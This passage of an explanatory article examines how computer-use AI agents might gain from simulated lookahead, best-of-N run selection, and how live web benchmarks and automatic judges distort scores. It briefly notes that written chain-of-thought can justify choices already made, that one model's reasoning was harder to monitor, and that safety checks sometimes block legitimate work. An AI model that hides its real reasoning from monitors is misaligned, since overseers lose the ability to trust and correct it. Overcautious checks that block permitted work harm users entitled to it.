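The review cut Sol's score by 17.7 points and Astra's by only 0.6. A better policy leaves a selector fewer mistakes to catch, and the same seems true of a safety check. The choice of tasks may exaggerate the contrast, because Sol would look worse than on ordinary tasks if OpenAI picked ones on which earlier models had misbehaved. The benchmark also doesn't measure how many useful actions the review blocked, and OpenAI acknowledges that its safety checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

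### Reasoning as unstructured lookahead

An agent that reasons before each action can look ahead to some extent without a separate world model or scorer. On the shop's home page, it might reason in its chain of thought that "Office Products" probably leads to furniture and school supplies, that "Electronics" probably leads to computers, and that the disks should be under computers. This text contains two candidate actions, a prediction for each, and a choice between them.

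No software forces a reasoning model to compare actions and predict their outcomes at every step. It may consider five actions on one page and only the first one it generates on the next. It may also predict the outcome of only the action it favours, as many agents did when Qian and colleagues gave them an optional simulator. But it can save effort on obvious steps and think further ahead on difficult ones.

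We can't tell from a strong result alone how an agent achieved it. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. It may work out the effects of its moves in advance, it may have learned good habits for exploring new environments during training, or it may learn quickly from each real move.

Reading an agent's chain of thought only partly shows whether it looks ahead. A model can write predictions that justify a choice it has already made, and it can make predictions without writing them down. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, partly because Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps.

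Experiments that change the predictions would be more informative. With an open model, researchers could edit the chain of thought so that it predicts computers under "Office Products" and furniture under "Electronics". If the model still clicks "Electronics", the written prediction probably didn't determine its choice.

Researchers could also change what a familiar control does. For example, a shop's search box could empty the cart, with a notice on the page explaining this. An agent that anticipates consequences should avoid the search box when the cart contains something it needs, but use the search box when the cart is empty. An agent that acts from habit would use the search box regardless of what is in the cart, and one that merely treats the notice as a warning would always avoid it.

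Neither experiment would show whether explicit lookahead is better than free reasoning. That requires giving the same model the same number of tokens twice, once to reason freely and once to propose actions, simulate their outcomes and score them.

### Lookahead on stronger policies

Researchers measured most of the published gains from simulated lookahead on older or smaller policies than the ones in the first table. The gains may not carry over to stronger policies, which need a more accurate selector. If every task takes ten steps that must all be right, an agent that completes 92.8 percent of tasks picks the wrong action about seven times in a thousand, and a selector that errs more often than that makes the agent worse. Recoverable mistakes relax this requirement, but a scorer with three verdicts is still unlikely to meet it.

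Some mistakes, such as the misplaced tap WM-R1 caught in simulation, are also becoming rarer without a simulator. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate the right element on a screen, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9 percent.

Agents have more room to improve on long tasks. Fable 5.1 missed at least one checkpoint on 58 percent of OSWorld 2.0 tasks. Foresight could prevent some of those failures if the agent could have predicted the consequences of the actions that caused them.

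The price of extra computation also matters more with these models. Running Fable 5 on the 100 BU Bench tasks cost \$580.87, or about \$7.26 for each task it completed. If lookahead doubled the cost and raised the success rate by 5 percentage points, each additional completed task would cost about \$116. A smaller world model could lower that cost if its predictions were good enough to improve a much stronger policy's choices.

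### Choosing among finished runs

Developers can also run an agent several times on the same task and select the best run, as Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) did in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Agents for Computer Use*. Their method, Behavior Best-of-N, turns each finished run into a short account of what each action changed on the screen. A model then compares these accounts and picks a run. On the original OSWorld benchmark, their agent scored 62.6 percent with a single run using GPT-5 and 69.9 percent when the method chose among ten runs.

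The judge chooses among runs after they finish. It compares real results, so it doesn't need a world model, and a wrong prediction can't affect its choice. But the agent has to carry out every run in full, including the bad ones. That works on copies of a desktop that all start in the same state, or for questions that only require reading. On a live shopping site, ten finished attempts to buy a disk could place ten orders.

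Choosing among whole runs also can't correct a mistake made partway through. If every run opens the wrong category and never recovers, there is no good run to choose. This may be one reason choosing among whole runs gained less than page-by-page search in Koh and colleagues' experiments.

### Blocked, changing and personal pages

A live website may block automated browsers. The bot detection in the *WebHarbor* experiments would have limited any agent to about 62 percent on Online-Mind2Web, so the GPT-5.4 agent that scored 92.8 percent must have had much better access. Better access can come from a different browser service or network address, neither of which involves lookahead or training.

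Content also changes between runs. If one agent searches for flights in the morning and another in the evening, they may get different prices and numbers of matching flights. Researchers can reduce this problem by running the agents alternately on the same day.

Logging in adds content that differs for each user, such as saved addresses, past orders and a half-full cart. A world model trained on public pages has no examples of this content and can't infer it from a button's label. The agent can also do more damage, because the account may have a saved payment card. Public benchmarks can't easily test logged-in browsing without giving agents real accounts.

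Live sites don't necessarily make a benchmark harder. Aigazine lists GPT-5.4 at 67.3 percent on WebArena-Verified, a checked version of WebArena. That is 25 points below its score on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites. The tasks and grading evidently matter more here than whether the sites are live.

### Errors in grading

A benchmark's software can't inspect a live site's database, so a person or a language model usually has to judge success from screenshots and the agent's final answer. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue and colleagues built an automatic judge for Online-Mind2Web that agreed with people about 85 percent of the time, more often than earlier automatic judges did.

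Let $r$ be the true success rate, $m$ the share of successes that the judge wrongly rejects, and $a$ the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The measured success rate is

$$\hat r = r(1-m) + (1-r)\,a$$

If a judge wrongly rejects 15 percent of successes and wrongly accepts 15 percent of failures, even a perfect agent scores only 85 percent. A score of 92.8 percent therefore requires a judge that rejects fewer successes, either because it is more accurate or because it is more lenient. A judge that accepted every success and half of all failures would give a score of 92.8 percent to an agent that succeeded 85.6 percent of the time.

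When evaluation error rates are the same for both agents, the measured difference between the agents is smaller than the true difference. With $m$ and $a$ both at 0.15, a true gain from 60 to 65 percent is measured as a gain from 57 to 60.5 percent. Unequal error rates, which are a risk in WebEvolver's results, can produce a measured gain when there is no true gain. This could also happen if lookahead changed how the agent phrased its answers.

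### Comparisons without a control group

When one commercial agent outscores another, the difference could come from the model's size, training or reasoning time, the surrounding software, or the browser, and these causes are hard to separate. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed Mind2Web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol, but that figure combines the change of model with an update to the software that runs the agent.

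A model's score may reflect more than one policy. R&D World notes that Fable 5 can switch to the older Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task when a safety classifier is triggered. For Fable 5.2, the Agents' Last Exam leaderboard leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model, so its score covers a slightly different set of tasks from other models' scores.

To measure what lookahead adds to such an agent, researchers would have to run it with and without lookahead and change nothing else. Outside researchers could do this by adding a world model and a scorer to a commercial model, though they couldn't remove any search the developer had already built in. Researchers would also need harder tasks, or more of them, than current live benchmarks offer. An agent that scores 92.8 percent on Online-Mind2Web fails only about 22 of the 300 tasks, and some of those failures may be blocked pages or grading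 mistakes. If lookahead fixed five of the failures and caused no new ones, the score would rise by 1.7 points, which is too small a gain to distinguish reliably from chance in a single run.
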